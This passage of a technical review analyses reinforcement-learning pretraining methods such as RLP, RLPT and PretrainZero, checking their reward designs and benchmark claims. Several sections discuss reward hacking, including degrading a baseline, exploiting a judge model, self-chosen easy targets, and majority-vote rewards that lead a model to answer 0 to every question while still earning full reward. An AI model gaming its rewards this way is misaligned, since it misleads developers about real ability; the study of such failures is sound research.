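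A second result concerns the randomness of thoughts. The policy may write a good thought or a poor one, so the probability that it really gives a token is the average over its possible thoughts. RLP averages the logarithms instead, and the average of logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t},c)\big]\le\log\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t},c)\big]$$

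For example, if two equally likely thoughts give "sunlight" probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, and the no-thought probability is 0.2, the average reward is 0.11 nats. The average probability is 0.3, and its log is 0.41 nats higher than the log of 0.2. RLP's objective is a lower bound on this improvement from averaging over many thoughts. The two are equal only if every thought leads to the same probability, as when the model ignores its thoughts.

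The bound is a reassuring guarantee, but it also means that RLP penalises variation in the quality of thoughts. A policy gets a higher reward from uniformly mediocre thoughts than from a mixture of excellent and terrible ones that gives the real token the same average probability. This may be one reason why, in Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experiments, training on log-probability shortened thoughts at first and kept them very short on material without checkable answers. Training then behaved much like ordinary fine-tuning without thoughts. Kwiatkowski and colleagues' method kept the second gradient term, so the result may not carry over to RLP. Hatamizadeh and colleagues do not report how thought length changed during training.

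### The lagged copy and reward hacking

Since the reward is a difference, it rises when the policy predicts better after a thought, but the policy could apparently also raise it by predicting worse without one. Suppose the probability of "sunlight" after a thought stays at 0.5 while the probability without a thought falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The reward rises from 0.92 to 1.61, even though the prediction after the thought is no better.

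Hatamizadeh and colleagues write that the copy is "intentionally lagged to mitigate reward hacking". They argue that a copy that followed the policy without delay would shrink the reward towards zero and invite degenerate strategies, while a frozen copy would become too outdated for comparison. They respond to the worry about a worsening baseline by arguing that the copy can only get worse if the policy gets worse first, which would immediately lower the first term of the reward.

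This reply doesn't work as it stands. The first term measures prediction after a thought, so a policy that lost its skill at direct prediction but still predicted well after thinking would incur no penalty, and this is the case that causes concern. A lag would only delay the benefit until the copy caught up.

The exploit fails for a simpler reason. Write $s_i$ for the log-probability of the real token after thought $i$, and $b$ for the no-thought score. All the thoughts in a group belong to the same text and the same target, so $b$ is the same for each of them. With $G$ thoughts in the group and bars for group averages, the advantage of thought $i$ is

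$$A_i=\frac{G}{G-1}(r_i-\bar r)=\frac{G}{G-1}\big[(s_i-b)-(\bar s-b)\big]=\frac{G}{G-1}(s_i-\bar s)$$

and $b$ has disappeared. Hatamizadeh and colleagues give an example with four thoughts, whose rewards are −0.80, −0.60, −0.50 and −0.30. The table adds a second case, in which the copy is worse at direct prediction and its score is one nat lower.

| Thought | Reward in the paper's example | Advantage | Reward with a worse copy | Advantage |
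|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.80 | −0.33 | 0.20 | −0.33 |
| 2 | −0.60 | −0.07 | 0.40 | −0.07 |
| 3 | −0.50 | +0.07 | 0.50 | +0.07 |
| 4 | −0.30 | +0.33 | 0.70 | +0.33 |
| *Average* | −0.55 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |

All four thoughts appear harmful with the original copy and helpful with the worse copy, but the policy receives the same update in both cases. Because RLP treats the reward as a fixed number, the no-thought score cannot affect the parameters in any other way. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as DeepSeek does, would not change this, since subtracting a constant does not change the standard deviation.

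Because RLP compares thoughts within a group, the policy gains nothing by getting worse at direct prediction, and this would be true even if the copy had no lag. For the same reason, the update is the same as if RLP rewarded the plain log-probability of the real token after a thought instead of the "information gain".

This undercuts the claim that RLP rewards only thoughts that measurably help prediction. In the paper's example, the fourth thought makes the prediction worse, yet the policy becomes more likely to write it. Hatamizadeh and colleagues acknowledge this and correctly argue that the policy should shift probability from worse thoughts to less bad ones, which raises the expected reward from −0.55 to −0.53. In the next two rounds, the fourth thought's reward rises to −0.10 and then to +0.05, but they chose these numbers for illustration, and the update does not guarantee that a harmful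 thought will become helpful. If every available thought distracts the model, training settles on the least distracting one, because the policy must always write at least one token of thought. The models in the previous section predicted far worse when they had to think first, so some of RLP's early progress may likewise consist of undoing harm.

An experiment on the speed of the copy fits the cancellation well. Hatamizadeh and colleagues varied the 0.999 in the update rule:

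| Share of the old copy kept at each step | Average benchmark score (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 38.82 |
| 0.995 | 39.21 |
| 0.999 | 39.54 |
| 0.9995 | 39.20 |

They describe the result as a bell-shaped curve with a clear peak at 0.999. But the scores span only 0.7 points, even though the slowest copy moves at a twentieth of the speed of the fastest. If their code follows the published algorithm, the setting has no effect on training, and the four runs are repeats of one experiment that differ only by chance. In that case, the spread of their scores is a useful measure of noise, and differences of less than a point elsewhere in the paper deserve little weight.

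The copy is still useful for measuring progress. If the average reward is positive, the model predicts better after thinking than the older model does directly, which developers can't tell from the advantages alone. The copy would also affect training if the method were changed in certain ways, such as sampling a single thought per position, skipping positions with negative rewards or averaging rewards across different positions.

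RLP gives the policy no reason to get worse at predicting tokens directly, without a thought, but it doesn't prevent this either, because it has no next-token loss and no penalty for drifting from the original model. Hatamizadeh and colleagues report that after RLP, the average loss of the 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 1.77 to 1.50 nats per token on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and from 1.06 to 0.86 on Nemotron-CrossThink, a collection of reasoning questions and answers. They do not state whether the model wrote thoughts during this test. If it did, the result shows that the objective works as intended but does not measure direct prediction. The policy also scores its own predictions, which is a separate concern for a later section.

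### Benchmark scores before further training

In the main experiments, Hatamizadeh and colleagues used RLP to train Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model, on a billion tokens of academic papers, mathematics textbooks and web pages. A control model continued ordinary pretraining on the same tokens. They also applied RLP to a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model from Nvidia. They took a version pretrained on 19.8 trillion tokens, trained it with RLP on 250 million more, and compared it with the finished base model, which had been pretrained on 20 trillion.

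| Average benchmark score (%) | Base model | Continued pretraining | RLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.32 | 30.85 | 36.03 |
| Nemotron, 12B | 42.81 | not run | 61.32 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.66 | not run | 65.00 |

Multiple-choice science accounts for more than nine-tenths of both RLP's average lead over continued pretraining on Qwen3-1.7B and the average gain on the Nemotron model. Each overall average combines one mathematics average with two science averages, so science has two-thirds of the weight. Both science averages come from the same three multiple-choice benchmarks, one using the model's most likely answers and the other using sampled answers.

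In mathematics the small model gained a lot from either kind of training. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, rose from 54.16% to 72.85% with continued pretraining and to 74.48% with RLP. The five mathematics scores average 36.9% after continued pretraining and 38.1% after RLP. (The published averages are lower because they divide the sum of five scores by six. Correcting this gives overall averages of 31.9% for the original model, 32.9% after continued pretraining and 38.1% after RLP, which leaves RLP's lead about the same.) On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, continued pretraining lowered the score from 50.08% to 41.95%, while RLP raised it to 56.14%.

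The Nemotron model's scores fell on two mathematics benchmarks, slightly on MATH500 (from 79.95% to 78.68%) and heavily on AMC23, a competition set (from 70.63% to 57.19%). Its MMLU score rose from 54.12% to 78.76%.

Generating 16 thoughts per document takes far more computation than reading the document once, so a control trained on the same amount of data is too weak. Hatamizadeh and colleagues therefore included a control with more data in a second set of experiments. The small base model averaged 34.19% on the benchmarks, which excluded AIME. RLP on 170 million tokens of Nemotron-CrossThink raised this to 43.36%. Ordinary pretraining reached 35.01% on the same number of tokens and 38.04% on 6 billion tokens, 35 times as much data. RLP's lead over the 6-billion-token control was 5.3 points. The paper's appendix reports a lead of 7.8 points, but it uses a control score from a different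 run.

This is the best-controlled result in the paper, and here RLP's lead extends to mathematics, where it is 5.9 points ahead. The comparison matches computation only approximately, counting each token of a thought as one token of ordinary training. Hatamizadeh and colleagues think this favors the control, because generating a token takes only about a third of the computation of training on one. But RLP also trains on the thoughts it generates, so it uses computation for both. The control also had no practice at thinking before continuing a text, so the comparison can't separate the effect of that practice from the effect of the reward.

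On the same small model, RLP also beat both of the RPT runs from the previous section. When both methods used the same Omni-MATH texts, RLP averaged 43.35%, 1.66 points more than RPT, although RPT had many more rewarded tokens. On Nemotron-CrossThink, with roughly equal numbers of rewarded tokens, RLP averaged 42.86%, 7.2 points more than RPT. That is a relative gain of 20%, although the appendix gives 16%, which doesn't match the scores. The model probably learns more from each target with RLP, and RPT probably makes up most of the difference when it has enough targets.

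The most surprising results come from limiting the length of the policy's output.

| Maximum length (tokens) | Mathematics (%) | Science (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no RLP | 35.96 | 32.11 | 34.03 |
| 64 | 1.12 | 21.88 | 11.50 |
| 256 | 5.02 | 23.14 | 14.08 |
| 512 | 22.63 | 26.67 | 24.65 |
| 1,024 | 45.65 | 32.14 | 38.89 |
| 2,048 | 48.06 | 36.29 | 42.17 |
| 4,096 | 47.98 | 36.45 | 42.21 |

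RLP with thoughts limited to 64 tokens left the model scoring 22.5 points lower than no RLP. Hatamizadeh and colleagues conclude that the length allowed for thoughts is the main influence on performance. They do not say whether the limit also applied during the tests. If it did, most mathematics solutions wouldn't have fitted. Otherwise, the model had learned to stop early and did so even on problems that need longer solutions. In that case, it could earn information-gain rewards throughout training while its ability to solve problems collapsed, so a rising reward would be poor evidence of better reasoning.

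### New reasoning or better answer formatting

A base model is trained to continue documents, so it often fails to answer in a form that a scoring program can read. It may list further questions or never choose an option. Training it to think, finish and state an answer can raise its score a lot without making it better at the subject.

Some of the base scores look suspiciously low. The Nemotron model's 25.25% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options, is about what random guessing would give. Hatamizadeh and colleagues also tried RLP on a much earlier version of that model, trained on 4 trillion tokens, which scored 11.59% on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%. For most questions, this model can't have produced a readable answer. RLP on a billion tokens then raised its GSM8K score from 29.56% to 81.42%. A model is unlikely to learn that much mathematics from one rewarded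 token per document.

The last column gives scores that the models' developers published for the same or nearly the same base models, which allows a direct check. These scores come from *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) and *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025).

| Benchmark score (%) | Base, as the RLP paper measured it | After RLP | Base, as its developer measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B: MMLU | 50.08 | 56.14 | 62.63 |
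| Qwen3-1.7B: MMLU-Pro | 28.17 | 34.62 | 36.76 |
| Qwen3-1.7B: GSM8K | 54.16 | 74.48 | 75.44 |
| Nemotron 12B: MMLU | 54.12 | 78.76 | 78.24 |
| Nemotron 12B: MMLU-Pro | 24.16 | 53.13 | 63.98 |
| Nemotron 12B: GSM8K | 72.31 | 85.98 | 91.66 |
| Qwen3-14B: MMLU | 76.56 | 80.59 | 81.05 |
| Qwen3-14B: MMLU-Pro | 59.20 | 65.53 | 61.03 |
| Qwen3-14B: GSM8K | 90.36 | 94.04 | 92.49 |

On the first two models, RLP raises the score to about the level the developer had already measured without RLP, or leaves it below that level. For these tests, the Qwen team put four or five solved examples in the prompt, which show a base model what an answer should look like. Nvidia did the same with five examples for MMLU-Pro. This strongly suggests that most of the headline gain, including the jump from 42.81% to 61.32%, comes from bringing out ability the models already had.

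Qwen3-14B is the exception, with base scores in the RLP paper already close to Alibaba's. Its overall gain is smaller, at 4.3 points, but after RLP it scores 4.5 points above Alibaba's figure on MMLU-Pro and 1.6 above it on GSM8K. The test conditions differ, so this doesn't prove better reasoning, but it is the best sign of it in these results.

Base scores depend heavily on the test conditions. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports 58.9% on MATH500 for Qwen3-1.7B-Base without further training, while Hatamizadeh and colleagues measured 48.45% before RLP and 58.48% after it. The same work found 14.3% on the hardest part of GPQA, again well below random guessing.

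*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured how much formatting contributed to the gains of models trained with verifier-based rewards on mathematics. Lyu gave multiple-choice tests outside mathematics to four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each a base model and a version trained from it, and scored the same outputs twice. The average gain was 22.5 points with scoring programs from public code, several of which expect the answer in a box, but 4.0 points with a program that also accepted answers stated in ordinary sentences. Formatting therefore accounted for about 82% of the gain, though it accounted for almost none of the gain in one 32-billion-parameter pair. RLP's largest gains are also on multiple-choice tests, but nobody has published such a rescoring for it.

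The choice of training text also made little difference. After RLP on 170 million tokens, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 41.4% with competition mathematics, 41.7% with academic papers and 42.1% with web pages. A billion tokens of the general mixture gave 40.9%, so six times as much text brought no further gain. Hatamizadeh and colleagues take this as evidence that RLP finds a reasoning signal in any kind of text. The same pattern would appear if the model mainly learned a general habit of thinking before it answers, since a small amount of almost any text would be enough to teach that.

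One published thought supports the same conclusion. The text is a news item about a school Christmas ornament competition, cut off after "The four winning classes will". The thought describes the article as covering the contest's logistics, predicts a detail such as what the winners receive, and includes a reminder to keep a neutral news tone. These are sensible remarks about how news items go, but they contain no chain of inference.

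A third possibility, besides formatting and reasoning, is that a model knows how to solve a problem but rarely starts with the right approach. Zhang and Lu (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model with a version trained with verifier-based rewards. On competition mathematics, forcing the base model to begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35% of the trained model's advantage. Using the trained model's token at the roughly 4% of positions where the two models' first choices differed recovered 90.5%. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) describes a continuing dispute over whether such training ever takes a model beyond what it could already do, since base models often solve more problems than their trained versions when both get very many attempts. Scores with many attempts would help settle the question for RLP, but Hatamizadeh and colleagues report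 none.

A low score at this stage can also be misleading. In *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of preparing a 30-billion-parameter model for training with a verifier, not including RLP. The method with by far the lowest average score before that training, 27.5%, had the highest afterwards. They traced its low initial score to inconsistent answer formats, which the verifier's rewards soon corrected.

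## Rewarding the prediction of whole sentences and masked passages

RPT and RLP have the model generate a thought to predict a single token, which often depends only on the writer's choice of words. In RLPT, Li and colleagues at Tencent have the model predict a whole sentence instead. They argue that a sentence carries more information per thought and usually takes more reasoning to predict.

A sentence's content can be worded in many ways, so a program that compares characters would give nearly every good prediction a reward of 0. RLPT instead uses a second language model, called a judge model, to compare the meaning of the prediction with that of the real text. PretrainZero keeps exact matching but has the model look for targets that can only be worded one way. Two designs from 2026 compare a model's internal states when it processes the predicted text and the real text.

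### From raw text to a reward in RLPT

RLPT has two versions, a September 2025 preprint and the paper Li and colleagues presented at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2026. Both start from web text such as Wikipedia and scientific papers, filtered to remove near-duplicates, personal information and passages that overlap with the benchmarks. The preprint also trained on curated mathematical questions and answers, and the 2026 version lists question-and-answer data among its sources.

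NLTK, a standard language-processing toolkit, then splits the text into sentences. In the 2026 version, a billion tokens yielded 23 million sentences. Li and colleagues dropped those that were shorter than 16 tokens, longer than 256, or preceded by more than 2,048 tokens of text. This left 9 million. They also tried having a language model divide the text into reasoning steps but saw no clear improvement.

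The preprint alternates between two tasks. In one, the model reads the text so far and predicts the next sentence. In the other, it sees the text on both sides of a missing sentence and fills the gap. The objective is a weighted sum of the expected rewards:

$$J=\mathbb{E}_{\text{next}}[r]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{middle}}[r],\qquad 0<\lambda<1$$

The 2026 version drops the missing-sentence task and keeps only the first term.

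A base model must learn to follow instructions and put its prediction between markers before it can start on either task, so Li and colleagues begin with a supervised stage. In the 2026 version, this stage consists of two passes over 100,000 examples of instruction following. The policy then writes eight responses to each prompt, and the judge model scores each prediction.

The judge reads the prediction and several sentences of the real continuation. It must answer 1 if the prediction has the same meaning as the beginning of the real text and 0 if it doesn't, without an explanation. The 2026 instructions also require the prediction to keep all the specifics, without simplifying or summarising. This score is the only reward used to compute the group-relative advantages.

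### A Fourier transform, and a reward that was too strict

The preprint's worked case is a text about the function that equals 1 between −a and a and 0 everywhere else. Its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves, is

$$\int_{-a}^{a}e^{-ix\xi}\,dx=\int_{-a}^{a}\cos(x\xi)\,dx-i\int_{-a}^{a}\sin(x\xi)\,dx=\frac{2\sin(a\xi)}{\xi}$$

In its thought, the trained model first summarises the text, in which the integral splits into a cosine part equal to 2 sin(aξ)/ξ and a sine part equal to 0. It concludes that the next sentence should combine the two. It then raises the possibility that the writer might turn to the special case ξ = 0, where the limit is 2a, in agreement with the general formula. Finally, it predicts a sentence that states the transform as 2 sin(aξ)/ξ. The thought contains some mathematics, but much of it is about what a writer would do next.

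Li and colleagues do not print the real continuation, so this example uses an invented one: "The sine integral vanishes. Hence F(ξ) = 2 sin(aξ)/ξ. At ξ = 0 the transform equals 2a." The table shows how a judge that follows its instructions literally would score four predictions under Li and colleagues' original reward and under its replacement.

| Prediction | Must match the next sentence | Must match some beginning of the real text |
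|---|---|---|
| The sine part contributes nothing. | 1 | 1 |
| The sine part contributes nothing, so F(ξ) = 2 sin(aξ)/ξ. | 0 | 1 |
| F(ξ) = 2 sin(aξ)/ξ. | 0 | 0 |
| At ξ = 0 the transform is 2a. | 0 | 0 |

All four predictions are true. The original, strict reward required exactly the content of the next sentence, and it failed mainly on cases like the second row. The amount of information in a sentence varies widely, from a single formula to the whole solution to a subproblem, and the model often predicted more than the target sentence contained. The preprint says this led to "numerous false positives", but the errors it describes are false negatives, good predictions that scored 0. Accepting any valid beginning of the continuation fixed this and led to longer responses and better results in mathematics.

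The last two rows still score 0 under the revised rule. A model that skips a step the writer spelled out, or makes a correct remark too early, gets the same reward as one that writes nonsense. Even when a judge compares meaning, the model has to predict the writer's order and pace.

In the 2026 experiments with Qwen3-1.7B, the revised reward reduced the number of prompts on which all eight responses failed, but such prompts still made up roughly 70% or more of the total.

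### What RLPT adds to its starting point

The preprint gives these results for Qwen3-4B. GPQA-Diamond is a 198-question subset of GPQA, and AIME24 is the 2024 edition of AIME.

| Score (%) | Base model | After the supervised stage | After RLPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 16.0 | 59.7 | 64.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 17.7 | 31.3 | 39.4 |
| AIME24 | 7.3 | 20.6 | 27.2 |

The supervised stage accounts for most of the rise from the base model. Much of that rise probably comes from better formatting, since the base model scores below random guessing on GPQA-Diamond. RLPT's own contribution is the gain from the second column to the third. On MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions, the gain of 5.1 points is far too large to be chance. The 8.1-point gain on GPQA-Diamond amounts to 16 more correct answers, and with Qwen3-8B the gain was only four answers. On AIME24, the gain is about two problems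 out of thirty, though this is averaged over 64 attempts at each problem.

The preprint has no control trained on the same text in the ordinary way, so these gains could come from the text rather than the reward. The curated mathematics makes this a serious possibility. It also makes predicting text harder to distinguish from solving problems. In one example from the 2026 version, a worked exercise asks how many legs a hen, six dogs and seven palpigrades (tiny arachnids) have in total, and five pupils answer 46, 52, 66, 78 and 82. The text stops after explaining that the total must leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. To predict the next sentence, the model works out all five remainders and finds that only 82 fits. This is real reasoning, and the reward for it is nearly the same as a verifier's, because the next sentence is the answer.

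The 2026 version adds ordinary pretraining as the missing control. After the supervised stage, one copy of each model continued pretraining on the full billion tokens, and another trained with RLPT on about 6% of them.

| Average of eight benchmarks (%) | After the supervised stage | Then ordinary pretraining | Then RLPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40.03 | 38.45 | 42.59 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.70 | 56.89 | 61.47 |
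| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 33.41 | 31.32 | 35.92 |

Li and colleagues highlight a gain of 4.6 points on Qwen3-8B, which is the difference between the last two columns. Ordinary pretraining made the model 1.8 points worse, so RLPT improved on the starting model by 2.8 points. For the other two models, the improvement was about 2.5 points. These gains are modest, but they appear in all three models, and the control rules out the explanation that any training on this text would have helped.

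These methods also require a lot of compute. A full pass over the data would take Qwen3-1.7B about 26,000 GPU-hours with RLPT and 51 with ordinary pretraining. RLPT still performed better when both methods had equal GPU-hours, but Li and colleagues attribute this to forgetting in the control model, which training made worse.

The RLPT paper also compares RLPT with the two token-level methods, RPT and RLP, on Qwen3-1.7B. RPT, rerun from the same supervised starting point, averaged 38.99%, about a point below where it began. This is good evidence for longer targets, at least on mixed web text and with equal numbers of prompts. The 37.55% given for RLP is weaker evidence because it comes from the RLP paper, where the model had no supervised stage, and that stage alone brought RLPT's model to 40.03%.

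The choice of judge made little difference. After 128 training steps with the default judge, OpenAI's large open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 41.69%. With judges of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, it averaged 41.49% and 41.08%. Perhaps these judgements are easy, or perhaps much of the gain doesn't depend on their accuracy. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a policy might learn to exploit the judge, which a later section discusses.

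### Choosing what to hide in PretrainZero

Xing and colleagues, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the social-media company Xiaohongshu, wanted to avoid using both the judge and the supervised stage. They trained only on Wikipedia because they suspected that a model could copy the reasoning in texts with worked solutions.

The first experiments tested three fixed rules for choosing targets, using Qwen3-4B-Base. Hiding random spans of several words worked less well than hiding a random next token, so longer targets aren't always better. Choosing among the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, roughly as RPT does, made training collapse, and soon every group of responses was either all right or all wrong. An uncertain token in a competition solution is often a hard but predictable step, while in raw Wikipedia text it may be a name, a date or a mistake that reasoning can't recover.

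PretrainZero trains one model both to choose which words to hide in a paragraph and to predict them. The model first reasons about what to hide, and is instructed to choose consecutive words that are moderately difficult to predict, with an answer that is short and as unique as possible. It then sees the paragraph with those words masked, reasons again and tries to recover them. Each training step uses 32 paragraphs, eight proposed masks for each paragraph and eight attempts at each mask, for a total of 2,048 predictions.

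Predictions earn the exact-match reward. If $a$ is the share of the eight attempts that succeed, the proposal of the mask earns

$$r_{\text{mask}}=\begin{cases}1-a & \text{if } a>0\\ 0 & \text{if } a=0\end{cases}$$

Xing and colleagues describe this as a min–max game in which the model raises the expected accuracy as predictor and lowers it as mask-maker. The exception for $a=0$ makes the game useful, because without it the best mask would be one that could never be recovered.

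Some arithmetic shows which masks the rule favours. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the expected reward for the mask is

$$(1-p)-(1-p)^8$$

where the second term removes the cases in which all eight attempts fail.

| Chance of recovering the mask | Expected reward for proposing it |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.26 | 0.65 |
| 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 |

The reward peaks at a success rate of about one in four. This handles the problem of obvious and unguessable tokens well, since the targets get harder as the predictor improves. (Xing and colleagues also offer a proof that their updates match the min–max game exactly. The proof equates the mask's advantage with minus the average advantage of the predictions for it, but that average is always zero within a group.) A model that sets its own targets might also learn to set convenient ones, a problem covered in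 the section on shortcuts.

Xing and colleagues presented the method at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They trained four base models for 2,000 steps and averaged the models' scores on general reasoning and mathematics benchmarks.

| Average score (%) | Base model | Random masks | PretrainZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 32.36 | 35.41 | 39.61 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.07 | 40.96 | 42.78 |
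| SmolLM3-3B | 16.23 | 20.25 | 23.41 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 38.88 | 40.38 | 43.55 |

Random masking is the most relevant baseline because it uses the same text and nearly the same task. It accounts for a third to two-thirds of the total gain, depending on the model. Having the model choose the masks adds another 1.8 to 4.2 points. SmolLM3-3B needed a hundred steps of random masking before it could start choosing its own masks.

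The controls without reinforcement learning are much less useful. Continued pretraining on the same Wikipedia text lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59.2% to 11.5%, about what guessing gives on a test with up to ten options. Xing and colleagues think the low quality of the text disrupted what the model had learned. The score could also have fallen because the model had started writing encyclopedia prose instead of answering the questions.

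Better answer formatting is less likely to explain PretrainZero's gains than those of the other methods. Xing and colleagues measured Qwen3-4B-Base at 51.9% on MMLU-Pro, whereas Li and colleagues measured what should be the same model at 16.0%. PretrainZero therefore started from a model that could mostly give readable answers, and it still gained 8.4 points, reaching 60.4%. A model is also unlikely to learn the format of a multiple-choice exam from Wikipedia, so this result is among the better evidence that predicting text can improve reasoning.

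The 10.6-point gain in mathematics is less well supported. More than half of it comes from two competition sets, AMC23 and AIME24, which together have about 70 problems. On AIME24, the score rose from 0 to 13.3%, or four problems. The paper describes each AIME24 score as an average over 32 attempts, but the scores for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B all correspond to whole numbers of problems, as they would if each problem had been attempted only once.

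In a separate test, training on Wikipedia led to better MMLU-Pro results than training on MathPile, a collection of mathematical texts. Xing and colleagues also varied the rules for valid masks. By default, they keep a mask if its words occur fewer than eight times in the paragraph. Training was also stable when they hid only one of several occurrences or allowed only complete words, but scores were lower.

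Xing and colleagues compare two models' responses to a passage about the racehorse Ralph Hanover, who "won seventeen additional [mask] events". The model trained on random masks answers "stakes" immediately. The PretrainZero model first discusses the sentence structure, weighs "stakes" against "championship" and mentions harness racing, then gives the same answer. Xing and colleagues present the longer response as a sign of stronger reasoning. However, both answers are correct and earn the same reward, so the example shows that the models respond differently but not whether the extra thought helped.

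### Comparing hidden states

A third way to allow for different wording is to compare what the predicted and the real text do inside a model. Hwang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction*, use this approach for models that compress everything they have read into a memory of fixed size. They call the task next-sequence prediction and the method REFINE. The model writes no thought. It simply continues the text for five tokens, and the reward is

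$$R=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\cos\big(\hat h_j,h_j\big)$$

where $\hat h_j$ and $h_j$ are the final-layer hidden states at the $j$-th predicted and real token. The cosine is 1 if the two states point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Hwang and colleagues motivate this with "automobiles move quickly" and "cars are fast", which mean the same but share no words. The examples they actually scored look different.

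| Real continuation | Prediction | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| loved every minute of it | enjoyed every minute of it | 0.961 |
| loved every minute of it | were so impressed by this | 0.566 |
| loved every minute of it | would not recommend it at | 0.463 |
| screen washer fluid are | screen washer software are | 0.922 |
| screen washer fluid are | screen washer fluids | 0.824 |

Predictions score highest when they repeat most of the real words in the same positions. For example, the nonsensical "screen washer software" scores higher than "screen washer fluids". Because the reward compares the states position by position, a paraphrase in a different order is at a disadvantage. The reward is smoother than an exact match, but on this evidence it measures meaning poorly.

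The choice of reward made little difference. Hwang and colleagues tested two models on LongBench, a collection of tasks with long texts. After REFINE with the similarity reward, LaCT-760M averaged 16.9 and DeltaNet-1.3B averaged 17.0, compared with 13.5 and 15.7 after ordinary training on the same 200 million tokens. When they instead rewarded the share of exactly matching tokens, the averages were 16.6 and 16.5. Ordinary training with at least as much computation as REFINE reached 14.7 and 16.8, which nearly closes the gap for DeltaNet. Scores peaked with continuations of five tokens and fell at seven, so this reward does not yet extend to continuations close to the length of a sentence.

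REFINE also takes one continuation from each of eight places in a document and standardises the eight rewards together. A continuation can therefore get a positive advantage just because its place in the document was easy to predict. The other methods avoid this problem by comparing responses to the same prompt.

Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, object that a model can raise its similarity score without its probabilities getting any better. Their method, energy-based fine-tuning, samples several continuations of the same text, usually a few tokens long and again without a written thought. A frozen copy of the original model turns each into a vector $\phi$ of features taken from three of its middle layers. Continuation $j$ of $n$ then earns

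$$r_j=2\,\phi(\hat y_j)\cdot\phi(y)-\frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq j}\phi(\hat y_j)\cdot\phi(\hat y_k)$$

The first term rewards similarity to the real text $y$, and the second penalises similarity to the model's other attempts. In the simplest case, with one-token continuations and features that only identify the token, the expected reward for a word is twice the share of writers who use it minus twice the share of the model's attempts that use it. In the earlier example, 60% of writers continue the text with "sunlight" and 40% with "light". A model that writes "sunlight" 90% of the time gets an average reward of −0.6 for that word and +0.6 for "light", which pushes it back towards the real proportions. With only the first term, "sunlight" would earn more than "light" however often the model wrote it.

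Jelassi and colleagues got better downstream results from a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model by training it on eight-token continuations than by ordinary fine-tuning. The model also had a lower next-token loss on held-out examples, even though ordinary fine-tuning minimises that loss directly. In principle, their reward is highest only when the model's continuations have the same distribution as real ones, but this requires features that can distinguish any two distributions of text. They hypothesise that their features come close to meeting this requirement.

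## Why a fixed text is said to be hard to game

Every one of these designs takes its reward from text that already exists, and some of their authors count this as a protection against cheating. Dong and colleagues make the boldest claim. They write that RPT's reward, because it comes directly from a rule, "inherently minimizes the risk of reward hacking" associated with learned reward models. They don't test this. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

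1. Someone other than the policy fixed the target.
2. The policy commits to its prediction before it sees the target.
3. A rule that the policy cannot influence compares the two.
4. Only better prediction raises the expected score.
5. Predicting hard tokens better takes reasoning worth having.

If the first three premises hold, the policy can't tamper with its score. It could still hack the reward by earning a high score without tampering, in ways that don't serve the purpose of the training. The last two premises are needed to rule this out, and they are harder to defend.

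### A target that the policy cannot move

A document does not change while a model trains on it. If all eight of RPT's responses predict "magnitude" where the author wrote "size", none of them receives a reward, even though they agree. Researchers also train reasoning models on targets that change with the model's outputs. When they have no answer key, they can sample many answers to a question, treat the most common one as correct and reward every response that gives it. They can also reward the model for being confident.

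Suppose a policy answers a question ten times, giving the right answer four times and the same wrong answer six times. The group-relative advantages are then:

| Response | Reward from an answer key | Reward from a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four right answers | +2/3 | −2/3 |
| Each of the six wrong answers | −4/9 | +4/9 |

When the majority vote picks a wrong answer, it rewards that answer and penalizes the correct one. Training then makes the wrong answer more common, which makes the next vote more lopsided. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this loop in detail. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a formal version, in which training on a majority vote drives the probability of the policy's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is right.

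Experiments show the same thing. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on its own majority answers to problems from the 2025 AIME, nearly all of which were wrong. The share of responses that agreed rose towards 100% while accuracy fell to zero. Agreement also rises when a model is learning the right answers, but in *From the Inside Out* (2026) it grew much faster when rewards came from voting than when they came from the real answers.

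*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that after 846 steps of training on science questions with a majority-vote reward, a 3-billion-parameter model gave 0 as its final answer to every question. On a problem about dissolving sucrose in water, it reached the correct answer of 68.4 grams in its reasoning but still gave 0 as its final answer. It received the full reward because all its responses agreed.

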